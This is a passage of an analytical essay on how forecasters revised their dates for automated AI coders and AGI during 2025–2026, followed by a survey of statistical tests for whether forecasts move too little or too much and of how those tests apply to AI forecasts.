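Only 0.6 of the five years came from measuring slower growth in the 80% time horizon than Lifland's old inputs implied. Most of the rest came from fixing the model. The old version assumed that if AI doubled the output of AI researchers, software would improve twice as fast forever, although ideas become harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. Both errors were in the old model from the start, so attributing all five years to disappointing AI progress in 2025 would overstate the disappointment about eightfold.

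Lifland's published date moved less than the model's. In April 2025 the model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but he published 2030 because he suspected unknown errors. The model did have errors, and they had made its date too early, as he had suspected.

In the December post, Kokotajlo mentioned private information that pointed to shorter timelines, and he expected his next revision to shorten them. A forecaster who can foresee the direction of the next revision should make at least part of it immediately. By his own account, the December date was probably a little too late.

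### April 2026

The next revision did go that way. By the constant-speed arithmetic, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time moved his forecast for the automated coder about 18 months earlier, and his cut in the required time horizon from three years to one moved it about six months earlier. He shortened the doubling time mostly because of new data. METR had released a new version of its task suite with a steeper trend, and three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast growth that had begun in 2024.

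Even so, the same data would have moved another forecaster less. In December Kokotajlo had attributed the fast growth to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and receives rewards for solving them. He expected growth to return to its long-run average once that training used most of the available computing power. Three months without a slowdown was modest evidence against this view, and he now treated the fast rate as the current one.

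Kokotajlo and colleagues give no reason for cutting the threshold except that Opus 4.6 was impressive. The cut was pure judgment, because no formula connects how impressive a model seems with the length of task an automated coder must manage. Kokotajlo could have chosen two years or six months on the same evidence.

Both forecasters also moved their TED-AI dates by about a year and a half. These dates moved as much as the automated coder dates because, in the model, evidence about coding changes only when the automated coder arrives. Other inputs, which barely changed in April, set the time from there to TED-AI. If the automated coder arrives earlier, TED-AI therefore arrives earlier by the same amount, as it would after a one-off jump, even when the cause is faster growth.

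The project also dated the milestone without the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared events with their *AI 2027* scenario and found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, with more data, they put the pace at about 75%.

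### August 2026

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates slightly earlier but changed their method much more. They had come to distrust the time horizon as a guide because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs. In December, Kokotajlo had wondered whether one month would be enough or whether 100 years would be needed. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach the second length almost three and a half years after the first.

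Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simple version of the method assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder at about May 2028. The table shows how that date shifts when one input changes.

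| Input changed | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Required factor of 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest | November 2027 |
| Programmers already four times as fast, the average in Anthropic's April survey | September 2027 |
| Programmers only 4% faster, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | spring 2030 |

The required factor now matters much less, but today's uplift matters a lot, and estimates of it range from 4% to fourfold. This is still an improvement because researchers can measure today's uplift with better studies, but they cannot measure a threshold that AI has not reached.

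The project also extrapolated the leading company's revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods independently gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift calculation before setting his own uplift inputs.

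They also clarified that the forecasts from August on assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this, while others had hardly considered it. Because the new data, new methods and new condition were introduced together, the small net change in the forecasts can't be divided between data and judgment.

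### November 2026

Three months later the forecasters moved their dates much earlier, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI caused most of the acceleration. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all the project's forecasters expected it in 2027. If that means a median of about October 2027, the expected time remaining fell by more than half. Doubling the speed of progress would halve that time by itself, so the revision is about as large as METR's estimate justifies, if the speed-up lasts.

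Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in several ways. The most interesting keeps the old model and inputs but discards every simulated future in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in the remaining futures is February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date was later, because the speed-up in those futures was growing more slowly. Cruder extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

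Discarding simulated futures that don't fit the evidence is Bayes' rule applied by a computer, so the forecaster can't adjust the result by feel. But the method relies on the model being roughly right, and this model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. The few futures that survive have extreme inputs. Typically, AI in them already matched the median human researcher's research taste by September 2026. If something outside the model caused the acceleration, the method attributes it to the wrong inputs and gives a date that is too early.

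Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) suggests such a cause. Anthropic has probably increased its computing power for experiments faster than usual, since more productive researchers can make better use of it. If it had grown at twice the usual rate, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli, whose earlier explainer had largely confirmed METR's findings, also doubts the staff reports of large speed-ups. A sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer implies that AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. However, OpenAI's question compared current models with the year-old GPT-5.2, so the 1.3 excludes any speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided.

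Tadepalli's strongest point is that METR's evidence is about AI research, while people with late dates for superintelligence mostly doubt the next step, from AI that can do AI research to AI that can do everything else. They think this step depends on things such as collecting data in other fields. METR's report contains no evidence on it, so the report should move their date for AI that can do AI research much more than their date for TED-AI. The project's model assumes the two steps are linked, which is why its forecasters could also give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028.

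### Greenblatt after GPT-5

Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 in August 2025, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. After GPT-5's release, Greenblatt was revising his own forecast of when AI could fully automate AI research. In early 2025 he had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps enough for a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was faster than the historical average, but there was no such leap.

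That result made a very early date less likely, because reaching one would now take a breakthrough. It also strengthened the case that the trend would continue for years, which Greenblatt saw as a reasonable argument for raising his probability by 2033. He judged that the disappointment outweighed this argument, so he lowered both probabilities, but by very different amounts.

| Full automation of AI research | Start of 2025 | August 2025 |
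|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

The chance of arrival before 2029 fell by two fifths, while the chance of arrival by the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. Half of the probability removed from the years before 2029 moved to 2029 through 2032. The median moved by perhaps a year, so anyone who looked only at the median would have missed most of the revision.

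Greenblatt's reasoning also explains why the early date was so sensitive to near-term progress. For AI to automate all AI research by the start of 2029, it would first have to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by about the start of 2028. The length of tasks it can do would have to double every 96 days, much faster than the 170 days he expected. It would then have to automate research engineering, and finally all AI research, within a year. Falling short at the first step makes the whole sequence less likely. A 2033 date is less sensitive because it leaves time for delays at every step.

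By April 2026 Greenblatt had moved the other way. In a comment under the update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, he put his median at early 2031 and gave a 25% chance by mid-2028. Another reader calculated that, at the latest doubling time of 125 days, AI would manage month-long tasks in February 2029. That was only six months earlier than Greenblatt had projected in August, yet his median had moved about two years. Greenblatt replied that the rest of the shift came from expecting faster progress, more acceleration from AI and an earlier start to steeper-than-exponential growth. He soon decided that his dates should be slightly later, and remarked that "my views aren't that stable on reflection".

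### What a model settles in advance

Publishing a model commits forecasters to a response before the news arrives. With Kokotajlo's April inputs, a one-off jump of one doubling in the time horizon moves the forecast for the automated coder about four months earlier. Because of the way the stages join, it moves the forecast for TED-AI by about the same amount. A published model also records how surprising a result would be. Without one, the forecasters could have told themselves in November that they had half expected METR's result, but they had a probability of under 4% on record and had to look for the mistake.

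But the inputs that determine the response are judgments, and a forecaster can change them in the same week as the news. The manual adjustments of one to one and a half years were about as large as the whole April revision. In August, Kokotajlo used a five-month doubling time for uplift, longer than the survey data suggested, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. The detail of the model may not constrain the date much either. According to METR, a simpler model that Thomas Kwa published in February 2026 put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Kokotajlo used the far more elaborate model, plus a year added by hand, and got 2031 for an AI that replaces all human researchers.

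### Repeat forecasters and the company they keep

Few other people publish models, but more publish dates. The forecasting company FutureSearch compared people who had published dates at least twice between 2023 and April 2026, with some measure of uncertainty, for roughly the same milestone, AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. In 2023 and 2024 most moved their dates earlier. During 2025 most moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date.

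Following individual forecasters avoids a problem with Metaculus, where newcomers can move the median. But FutureSearch's comparison of individuals is loose. It treated a superhuman coder and the automation of 99% of remote work as similar enough to compare forecasts of the two, and acknowledged that some of the forecasters might object. It also estimated many of the uncertainty ranges and grouped the forecasts into four dates, so one made in August 2025 counts as "late 2025". A forecaster who changed definitions between two dates would appear to have changed their mind.

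The agreement among these forecasters also makes the evidence look more independent than it was. They read and talk to one another, and several of the recorded reasons for their revisions involve other people on the list or close to it. If ten forecasters move their forecasts earlier in the same four months, they may be responding to the same few models and to each other's posts, so the tenth revision adds little evidence to the first. Determining whether the reversals of 2025 and 2026 were overreactions requires statistical tests on longer records.

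In November 2026 more forecasters moved the same way. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. The two dates alone aren't enough to tell whether new data or a new view of old data produced the change. Mowshowitz suspects that many of that month's revisions came from a new view of old data, and he thinks people should have made them months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed. He also worries that some revisions went too far, and puts the chance of an AI that can replace human researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

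These forecasters are atypical. Someone who expects AGI in the 2060s has little reason to model it and revise the date every quarter, so the published record mostly contains people who think it is close. In January 2026, before the rapid revisions began, Kokotajlo's median was 2030 and Lifland's was 2035, while the expert panel's was 2050 that spring. The quick responses of forecasters who publish revisions are therefore a poor guide to how AI researchers or superforecasters respond, though these forecasters aren't necessarily less accurate. Todd scored several groups against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most and AI experts less, while the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

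In 2021, when his median forecast was 2060, Lifland discounted the views of people in AI and AI safety because he thought the field attracted those who expected AGI soon.

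## Statistical tests for forecasts that move too little or too much

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his median date for AGI earlier five times, from about 2060 to 2031. Each change may have been reasonable given the news at the time, but a forecaster who keeps moving in one direction may be underreacting to evidence, and one who keeps moving back and forth may be overreacting. Psychologists and economists have tested for both faults since the 1960s. Their tests can be used before AGI arrives because they compare forecasts with one another or with outcomes that are already known.

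### The martingale property

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 and expects an informative result next year. A good result, which has a 25% chance, would raise the forecast to 50%, and a bad one would lower it to 10%. Probability theory requires today's forecast to equal the average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, and here it does: 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. If the forecaster thought the good result had a 60% chance and would still update to the same two forecasts, the average would be 34%, so today's forecast should be 34% too.

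A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. The rule concerns only the average revision, so rational forecasters can sometimes predict the direction of their next one, although people often summarize the rule by saying they can't. The forecaster in the example is 75% sure of lowering the forecast next year, but the likely fall of 10 points is a third the size of the unlikely rise of 30, so the expected change is zero.

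The rule also limits how often a small probability can become a large one. If a forecast of 1% rose to 10% in more than a tenth of possible futures, those futures alone would bring the average above 1%. The superforecasters who gave AGI by 2030 a 1% chance in 2022 should therefore have been at least 90% sure that their forecast would never reach 10%.

### Expecting to be more alarmed later

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about the risks of advanced AI, applies the rule to the many people who become much more worried about AI after trying a newly released, better model. Their reaction makes sense if the model surprised them. But people who already expect better models, and expect to be alarmed by them, have a reason to be alarmed now.

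Soon after GPT-4 came out, Carlsmith gave an example about GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", a 50% chance of catastrophe if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't, which makes the overall chance of catastrophe 42%. But while GPT-6 is still hypothetical, the same person might put the chance of catastrophe given a scary smart GPT-6 at only 20%, which makes the overall chance 18%. If the person would in fact jump to 50% on seeing the model, the 18% was too low from the start.

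Carlsmith admits to a mistake of this kind. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant systems would exist by then. These numbers imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if people build the systems, and he realized he would be far more worried than that when he faced such machines. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

The argument also applies to dates. A forecaster might have a mean date for AGI of 2050 and be 80% sure that agents will do a month's work unaided within a year. If seeing such agents would move the mean date to 2035, and not seeing them would move it to 2060, the probability-weighted average is 2040. The forecaster should therefore move the date ten years earlier now.

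A forecaster whose estimate has risen steadily need not jump to wherever the trend seems to lead. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives an example. Suppose that AI will cause a catastrophe unless somebody, at some random time, works out how to make it reliably do what people intend. Every year without a solution makes catastrophe slightly more likely, while a solution would cut the probability to almost nothing. The forecast will probably rise slowly for years, and the small chance of a steep fall balances the likely small rises. Carlsmith accepts cases like this one.

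A reader of that essay adds that a steady trend can also come from counting the same evidence several times. If one acquaintance after another announces an earlier date for AGI based on the same few results, a forecaster who moves a little each time can move too far, and should then move back. This is a risk for forecasters who read one another's posts, as most of those with published models do.

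### Why the rule doesn't cover median dates

The martingale rule holds for the probability of arrival by a fixed year and for the mean date, because both are averages over possible futures. It doesn't hold for the median date, which surveys and platforms usually publish. In the earlier example of two routes to AGI, the mean date moved in even steps while the median jumped.

If a forecast distribution is skewed, its median should drift in a predictable direction. When a milestone arrives, the mean and the median both equal the arrival date. The mean can't drift on average before then, so the median must move toward it on average. In most long-range forecasts the mean is later than the median, so the median should tend to move later.

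The mean forecast date can be much later than the median. In late October 2025, the Metaculus forecast for general AI had its median 7.6 years away, with a quarter of the probability before 3.0 years and a quarter after 19.6. A lognormal curve, which is a bell curve in the logarithm of the waiting time, fits these three numbers almost exactly. Its mean is 20 years away, in 2045, about 12 years after the median. The exact figure depends on the curve's far tail, which Metaculus users have probably thought little about. But a crowd with roughly these beliefs should expect its median to slip later, so a delay in the median is weak evidence of pessimism. A forecaster who thinks the milestone may never arrive has no mean date, so only their probabilities of arrival by fixed years can be tested.

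Even a forecaster who says every year that AGI is 20 years away can be coherent. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year and the mean wait is 20 years. The chance of arrival within a given year is 1 − e^(−1/20), or 4.9%. If the year passes without AGI, the wait is still 20 years, so the mean date has moved one year later. If AGI arrives, it does so half a year into the wait on average, about 19.5 years earlier than the mean date. The two possibilities balance:

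0.951 × 1 year later = 0.0488 × 19.5 years earlier

This forecaster has a 61% chance of moving the date a full ten years later over the next decade without making any mistake. (If the 20 years are a median and not a mean, the yearly chance is 3.4%.)

A forecaster who gives the same expected wait for AGI every year can justify it by assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival, but this has the odd implication that nothing learned during the year matters except whether AGI arrived. Neither a record time horizon nor a long stagnation could change the forecast. Anyone who thinks measured progress is evidence of how far away AGI is can't keep giving the same wait. The assumption also becomes harder to defend as time passes, since a mean wait of 20 years leaves only a 5% chance of 60 years without AGI.

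### Nordhaus: do revisions predict the next revision?

The economist William Nordhaus proposed the simplest test in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). If a forecast uses all the information in past forecasts, its revisions can't correlate with earlier revisions. Suppose a year's news justifies moving a forecast date four years earlier. A forecaster who moves it two years at first, then one more year, then another six months is underreacting, and the revisions all have the same sign. A forecaster who moves it six years earlier and then two years back is overreacting, and the revisions have opposite signs.

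Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, the revisions were positively correlated, which indicates underreaction.

The test is attractive for AGI forecasts because it can be run before outcomes are known, but it requires many revisions. Nordhaus and Durlauf examined about 1,200 revisions in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, made between 1978 and 1982 by four major forecasters and their consensus. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England study of UK inflation, uses fund managers' monthly forecasts of seven inflation figures, with about 23 forecasts for each. Clements (1997) shows in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* that pooling several events makes the test more powerful when each event has only a few forecasts.

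### Coibion and Gorodnichenko: do revisions predict errors?

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, use outcomes as well. Their regression is

outcome − forecast = c + β × (forecast − previous forecast) + error

If forecasters fully account for news, their revisions don't predict the remaining error, and β is zero. If β is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, so forecasters moved too little. If β is negative, they moved too far.

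The working paper version, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), applies this test to the average inflation forecast of US professional forecasters from 1969 to 2010 and finds a β of 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation typically came in 1.23 points above the new forecast. A full response would have been a rise of 2.23 points, so forecasters gave new information about 45% of the weight it deserved.

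This doesn't prove that any individual forecaster was irrational. If each forecaster sees a different, noisy part of the news and sensibly discounts it, the average forecast will lag behind what they collectively know. A forecaster who wants to tell clients a consistent story will also revise in small steps, and Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that this produces the same regression result. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues also build on the regression in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), whose title refers to the opposite bias.

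Coibion and Gorodnichenko also found that forecasts lag less when news is hard to miss. The lag shrank a few quarters into recessions, and forecasts after the attacks of September 2001 showed hardly any. AI researchers may have behaved similarly, since their forecast date for HLMI hardly moved until the survey after ChatGPT.

### Augenblick and Rabin: how much should a probability move?

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should be learning something. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

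Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, then 25%, 15% and 40%.

| Forecast | Change | Squared change | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | – | 0.0900 |
| 25% | +0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 |
| 15% | −0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.1275 |
| 40% | +0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.2400 |
| Total | | 0.0950 | fall of −0.1500 |

Movement is 0.095, but uncertainty has risen by 0.15, so the fall in uncertainty is −0.15. The forecaster has changed course twice and is less sure than at the start. This looks like overreaction, but the equality between movement and the fall in uncertainty holds only on average over many questions, and a single series can depart from it by chance.

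The departure can be large. If the milestone arrives by 2035, the last step, from 40% to 100%, brings total movement to 0.455, while uncertainty falls from 0.09 to zero. By Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound, a rational forecaster who starts at 10% could still produce that much movement up to a fifth of the time (0.09 ÷ 0.455). Augenblick and Rabin (2019) calculate that a finished series starting at 10% is suspicious at the 5% level only if its total movement exceeds 1.64.

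A single series of forecasts cannot show that a forecaster moved too little. For example, a politician might be sure to win unless he makes a blunder, with a tiny chance of one each day. A rational observer's confidence that he will win can then climb from 50% to 100% in steps too small to notice. Similarly, a small probability of AGI by 2030 that falls to zero month by month involves hardly any movement.

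How much a probability should move depends on how the evidence arrives. Thomas Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, considers a probability that starts at 50% and changes one point at a time. Reaching 0% or 100% takes 2,500 changes on average, which is four or five a week if the question settles in ten years. A commenter describes the opposite extreme, in which no evidence arrives until the event happens or the ten years run out. The forecast then falls by about a tenth of a point in a typical week and jumps only if the event occurs. Both patterns are rational, and Kwa and the commenter agree that both kinds of model exist. A long-range forecast that barely moves is therefore coherent only if the forecaster expects little evidence along the way.

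Testing a mean date also requires the forecast's variance, which few published AGI dates include. A ten-year shift could be routine for a forecaster with a standard deviation of 30 years and absurd for one with a standard deviation of three. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the expected squared movement of the mean equals the expected fall in variance. In the earlier pass-through example, with a correlation of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 15 years, a typical surprise moves the date three years, and the variance falls by 4% of 225, which is 9, or three squared.

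### Evidence from experiments, tournaments and markets

The oldest finding is underreaction. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues filled bookbags with different proportions of two colors of poker chips. They drew chips from one bag and asked people how likely it was that the chips came from each. People's estimates moved in the right direction but not far enough, which Edwards called conservatism. Later experiments mostly agreed. But in a review of 21 papers on such experiments, the economist Daniel Benjamin lists no case in which a single draw was weak evidence, meaning that it should have left the probability of the likelier bag below 60%.

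Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested how people respond to evidence of different strengths. Each of 500 people saw one card from either a deck with more spades or a deck with more diamonds, and estimated how likely it was to have come from each deck. The researchers varied how unequal the decks were. People's estimates were too low when the card should have made one deck at least two thirds likely, and too high when it should have made that deck less than 60% likely. They treated the weakest cards as twice as informative as they were. A follow-up with different starting probabilities gave the same result.

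An earlier version, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), fits a formula to the answers. If S is the logarithm of the factor by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds, people respond on average as if that logarithm were 0.88 × S^0.76. They overreact to evidence that multiplies the odds by less than about 1.8 and underreact to stronger evidence.

| Evidence | Correct factor on the odds | Factor that the formula predicts |
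|---|---|---|
| A weak surprise | 1.2 | 1.27 |
| Ten weak surprises, taken one at a time | 6.2 | 11 |
| The same ten surprises, taken as one piece of news | 6.2 | 4 |
| Olympiad gold, for the 2022 superforecasters | 15 | 6.5 |

The last row uses an assumed 30% chance of gold in 2025 if AGI arrives by 2030. A superforecaster with the average participant's bias would have raised their probability of AGI by 2030 from 1% to about 6%, not to the 13% that Bayes' rule requires.

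The middle rows suggest that someone who follows AI news daily could overreact while someone who answers a survey every two years underreacts to the same events. This extrapolates from card games, and another result from the experiments counts against it. People who saw several cards gave too little weight to how many they had seen, so ten separate surprises may move a forecaster less than the formula implies.

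Card games are artificial, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win at different points in a game. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, when each basket does more to decide the game. In betting on about 260,000 sporting events, and in roughly 20 years of options on the S&P 500 stock index, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little near the end. For the options, the change came about two weeks before expiry. If AI forecasts followed this pattern, long-range forecasts would move too much and short-range forecasts too little.

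Forecasts of world events similarly move too much. Augenblick and Rabin analyzed 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 people made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second, so the excess was partly a personal trait. The organizers paid them for taking part, not for accuracy, which may have made them careless. On the betting exchange Betfair, where mistakes cost money, the excess was under 5%.

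In *Excess Volatility*, Giglio and Kelly (2016) compared the prices of contracts whose payoffs depend on the same quantity at different dates. If a short contract's price shows that a shock will fade quickly, the price of a long contract should hardly respond to it. For contracts on the future volatility of the S&P 500, the two-year price varied 2.15 times as much as the short contracts justified. Long prices overreacted in every market they studied, though only slightly for US Treasury bonds. This result could come from an error in their model of prices rather than from investors overreacting. In the published version, Giglio and Kelly (2018) call it "difficult to reconcile" with standard models, whereas in the working paper they had called it irreconcilable. Hanson, Lucca and Wright (2017) also find a temporary overreaction in interest rates, with long-term rates rising too much when short-term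 rates rise.

In an experiment, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023, *Overreaction in Expectations*) asked participants to forecast random series. The researchers had generated the series themselves, so they knew the correct forecast without having to decide which model was right. Participants overreacted to the latest number, and overreacted more when forecasting further ahead.

*Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, by Halperin and Mazlish, has the survey evidence closest to the AI case. It covers average forecasts of economic variables in 89 countries since 1989, up to ten years ahead. Forecasts a year ahead or less underreact, while those two or more years ahead overreact, and the bias grows with distance. This is the opposite of the claim that forecasters revise short-range predictions and leave long-range ones alone.

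### Why this may not carry over to AI

Most economic variables drift back toward a normal level, so a surprise should change long-range forecasts only a little, and forecasters can easily change them too much. In the simplest model, each year's deviation from the normal level is ρ times the previous year's deviation plus a new shock. A one-unit shock adds ρ^n units to the deviation n years later. After ten years, 0.1% of the shock remains if ρ is 0.5, 35% if ρ is 0.9, and all of it if ρ is 1.

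Inflation under a trusted central bank has a low ρ over several years. If prices rise 5% this year and the bank's target is 2%, people expect it to raise interest rates until inflation is back near 2%. Economists call such expectations anchored. A forecaster is then right to leave the ten-year inflation forecast at 2%, even if this year's surprise was large. It is less clear how much a formal target contributes. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that adopting one had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on how closely professional forecasters followed inflation, at least in countries where inflation was already stable.

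AI capability has no long-run average to return to. A company can't take back a better method once it has published it, so a real jump in the time horizon lasts, as in a series with persistence ρ = 1. A lasting increase in the growth rate has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast looks. Afrouzi and colleagues found that people overreact less when a series is more persistent. The economic findings are therefore a reason to doubt that people neglect long-range forecasts in general, but they don't show that forecasters overreact to news about AI.

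### The tests on AI forecasts

Nobody seems to have published any of these tests on forecasts of distant AI milestones. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting has no resolved predictions to check calibration against, and they describe the shift to earlier dates as consistent across several methods. Nordhaus's test is designed to detect a consistent shift, so rough versions of the tests are worth trying on the published numbers.

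The AI Impacts surveys provide only one pair of revisions per milestone for Nordhaus's test. The HLMI date moved one year earlier and then 13 years earlier, which suggests underreaction. The FAOL date moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier, which suggests overreaction. The same researchers answered both questions in each survey, so at most one of these labels fits them well. The one-year move is also too small to mean much, and different people answered each survey.

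The Metaculus forecast for general AI has a longer record, with eight published medians from late 2024 to the second half of 2026. These give seven revisions and six pairs of neighboring revisions. Regressing each revision on the one before gives a coefficient of −0.56, with a standard error of about 0.37. A negative coefficient suggests overreaction, but most of its size comes from one episode, when the forecast date moved more than two years closer after o3 and then three and a half years further out. Without that pair, the coefficient is −0.17.

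Pure noise also produces a coefficient near −0.5. If a crowd's true opinion never changes and every reading is off by a random amount, a reading that is too early will usually be followed by a later one. The Metaculus weighting pushes the coefficient in the positive direction, because old forecasts lose weight slowly and spread the effect of news over several readings. On the easier Metaculus question, by contrast, the median moved later four times in a row between August 2025 and June 2026. Nordhaus's test would count this as underreaction, although the passing of early dates explains part of the drift.

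Kokotajlo's record points to underreaction. From 2018 to April 2026 his median date changed nine times, moving earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier again. Six of the eight pairs of consecutive changes went in the same direction, and at least that many would match by chance 14% of the time. Including the moves to earlier dates in August and November 2026, eight of ten pairs match, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. But the milestone changed during this period, and he published some revisions only because a conversation or a new model prompted him to.

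A deeper problem with applying Nordhaus's test to a single event is that rational revisions are uncorrelated only on average over all possible futures, and AI forecasters all observe the same one. In the example of two routes to AGI, if present methods are enough, most surprises will favor that route, and a rational forecaster's mean date will move from 2045 to 2031 in steps that are mostly toward earlier dates. Economists avoid this problem by pooling inflation forecasts for many different years. AGI will arrive only once, so a hundred forecasters who all moved their dates earlier provide little more evidence than one.

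Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test needs forecasts that people revised and that then came due. Four AI forecasts come close.

| Forecast | First forecast | Revised forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 11% | 51%, after o3 | 40.7% |
| METR's 50% time horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra) | 24 hours | over 100 hours | on course for about 50 hours |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | about 2051 | January 2026 | still open in the second half of 2026 |
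| AI solves a Millennium-level problem (AI researchers) | 2050 | 2054 | 2026 |

In all four cases, the error left after the revision has the opposite sign from the revision, which would count as overreaction in the regression. The first three do look like mild overreaction. The FrontierMath forecast rose by 40 points and ended 10 points too high, a β of about −0.26. However, the two FrontierMath forecasts came from different people, and the four cases are not a random sample.

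The fourth case shows how the regression can mislead. Researchers moved the date four years later, and AI solved such a problem 28 years before the new date. In the regression, this looks like overreaction, but the researchers seem to have missed the relevant evidence, and their small revision may have been noise.

Adding more distant milestones as AI reaches them would create a different bias. A milestone that forecasters expected in the 2040s can be resolved by 2026 only if it came early. Nearly every error among the resolved cases will therefore be a forecast that was too late, and every forecaster who had moved their date earlier will appear to have moved it too little. Forecasts of whether AI will succeed by a fixed date avoid this bias because they can be scored whether or not it does.

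Short-range benchmark forecasts have fixed dates. After the underestimates on MATH and MMLU in 2021, forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and experts were even further off, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Two errors in the same direction suggest that people did not correct enough after the first contest. But scores on the two tests rise and fall together, so this is closer to two observations than four. The benchmark forecasts for 2025 were also about right overall.

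Augenblick and Rabin's test is the most promising for AI, because it works on forecasts of questions that haven't resolved yet. It mainly requires a probability for a fixed year, and Greenblatt has published three for the full automation of AI research before 2029. They were 25% in early 2025, 15% that August and at least 25% in April 2026. Movement was at least 0.02, while uncertainty ended no lower than it began. That is too much movement by this test, though this could easily happen by chance with three forecasts from one person.

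A version of this test can be applied to 264 people's answers to the expert panel's question about AI's impact by 2040. About 26% of them changed their expected level by more than one point in nine months, so the average squared movement was at least 0.26. If they were rational, the variance of their own forecasts should have fallen by at least that much on average. A typical panelist's variance was about 0.64 in spring 2026, so it would have had to be at least 0.9 nine months earlier. That would mean nine months of news removed more than a quarter of the uncertainty about a question that runs to 2040, which is hard to believe. Many panelists probably moved too much, mostly because of random variation in their answers. Most such errors cancel in the average of the experts' answers, which rose by only 0.2, so an average can be steady, or even move too little, while individuals move too much.

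The test's result also depends on which arrival year it uses. In June 2026, Metaculus users gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by February 2033, and in the second half of the year they gave it about 60%. Movement was 0.01, and uncertainty fell by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.24. This match doesn't show whether the crowd moved too little or too much, because the two are equal for any step that starts from exactly 50%. The test has to use years well before or after the old median date, since it can never find a fault at that date.

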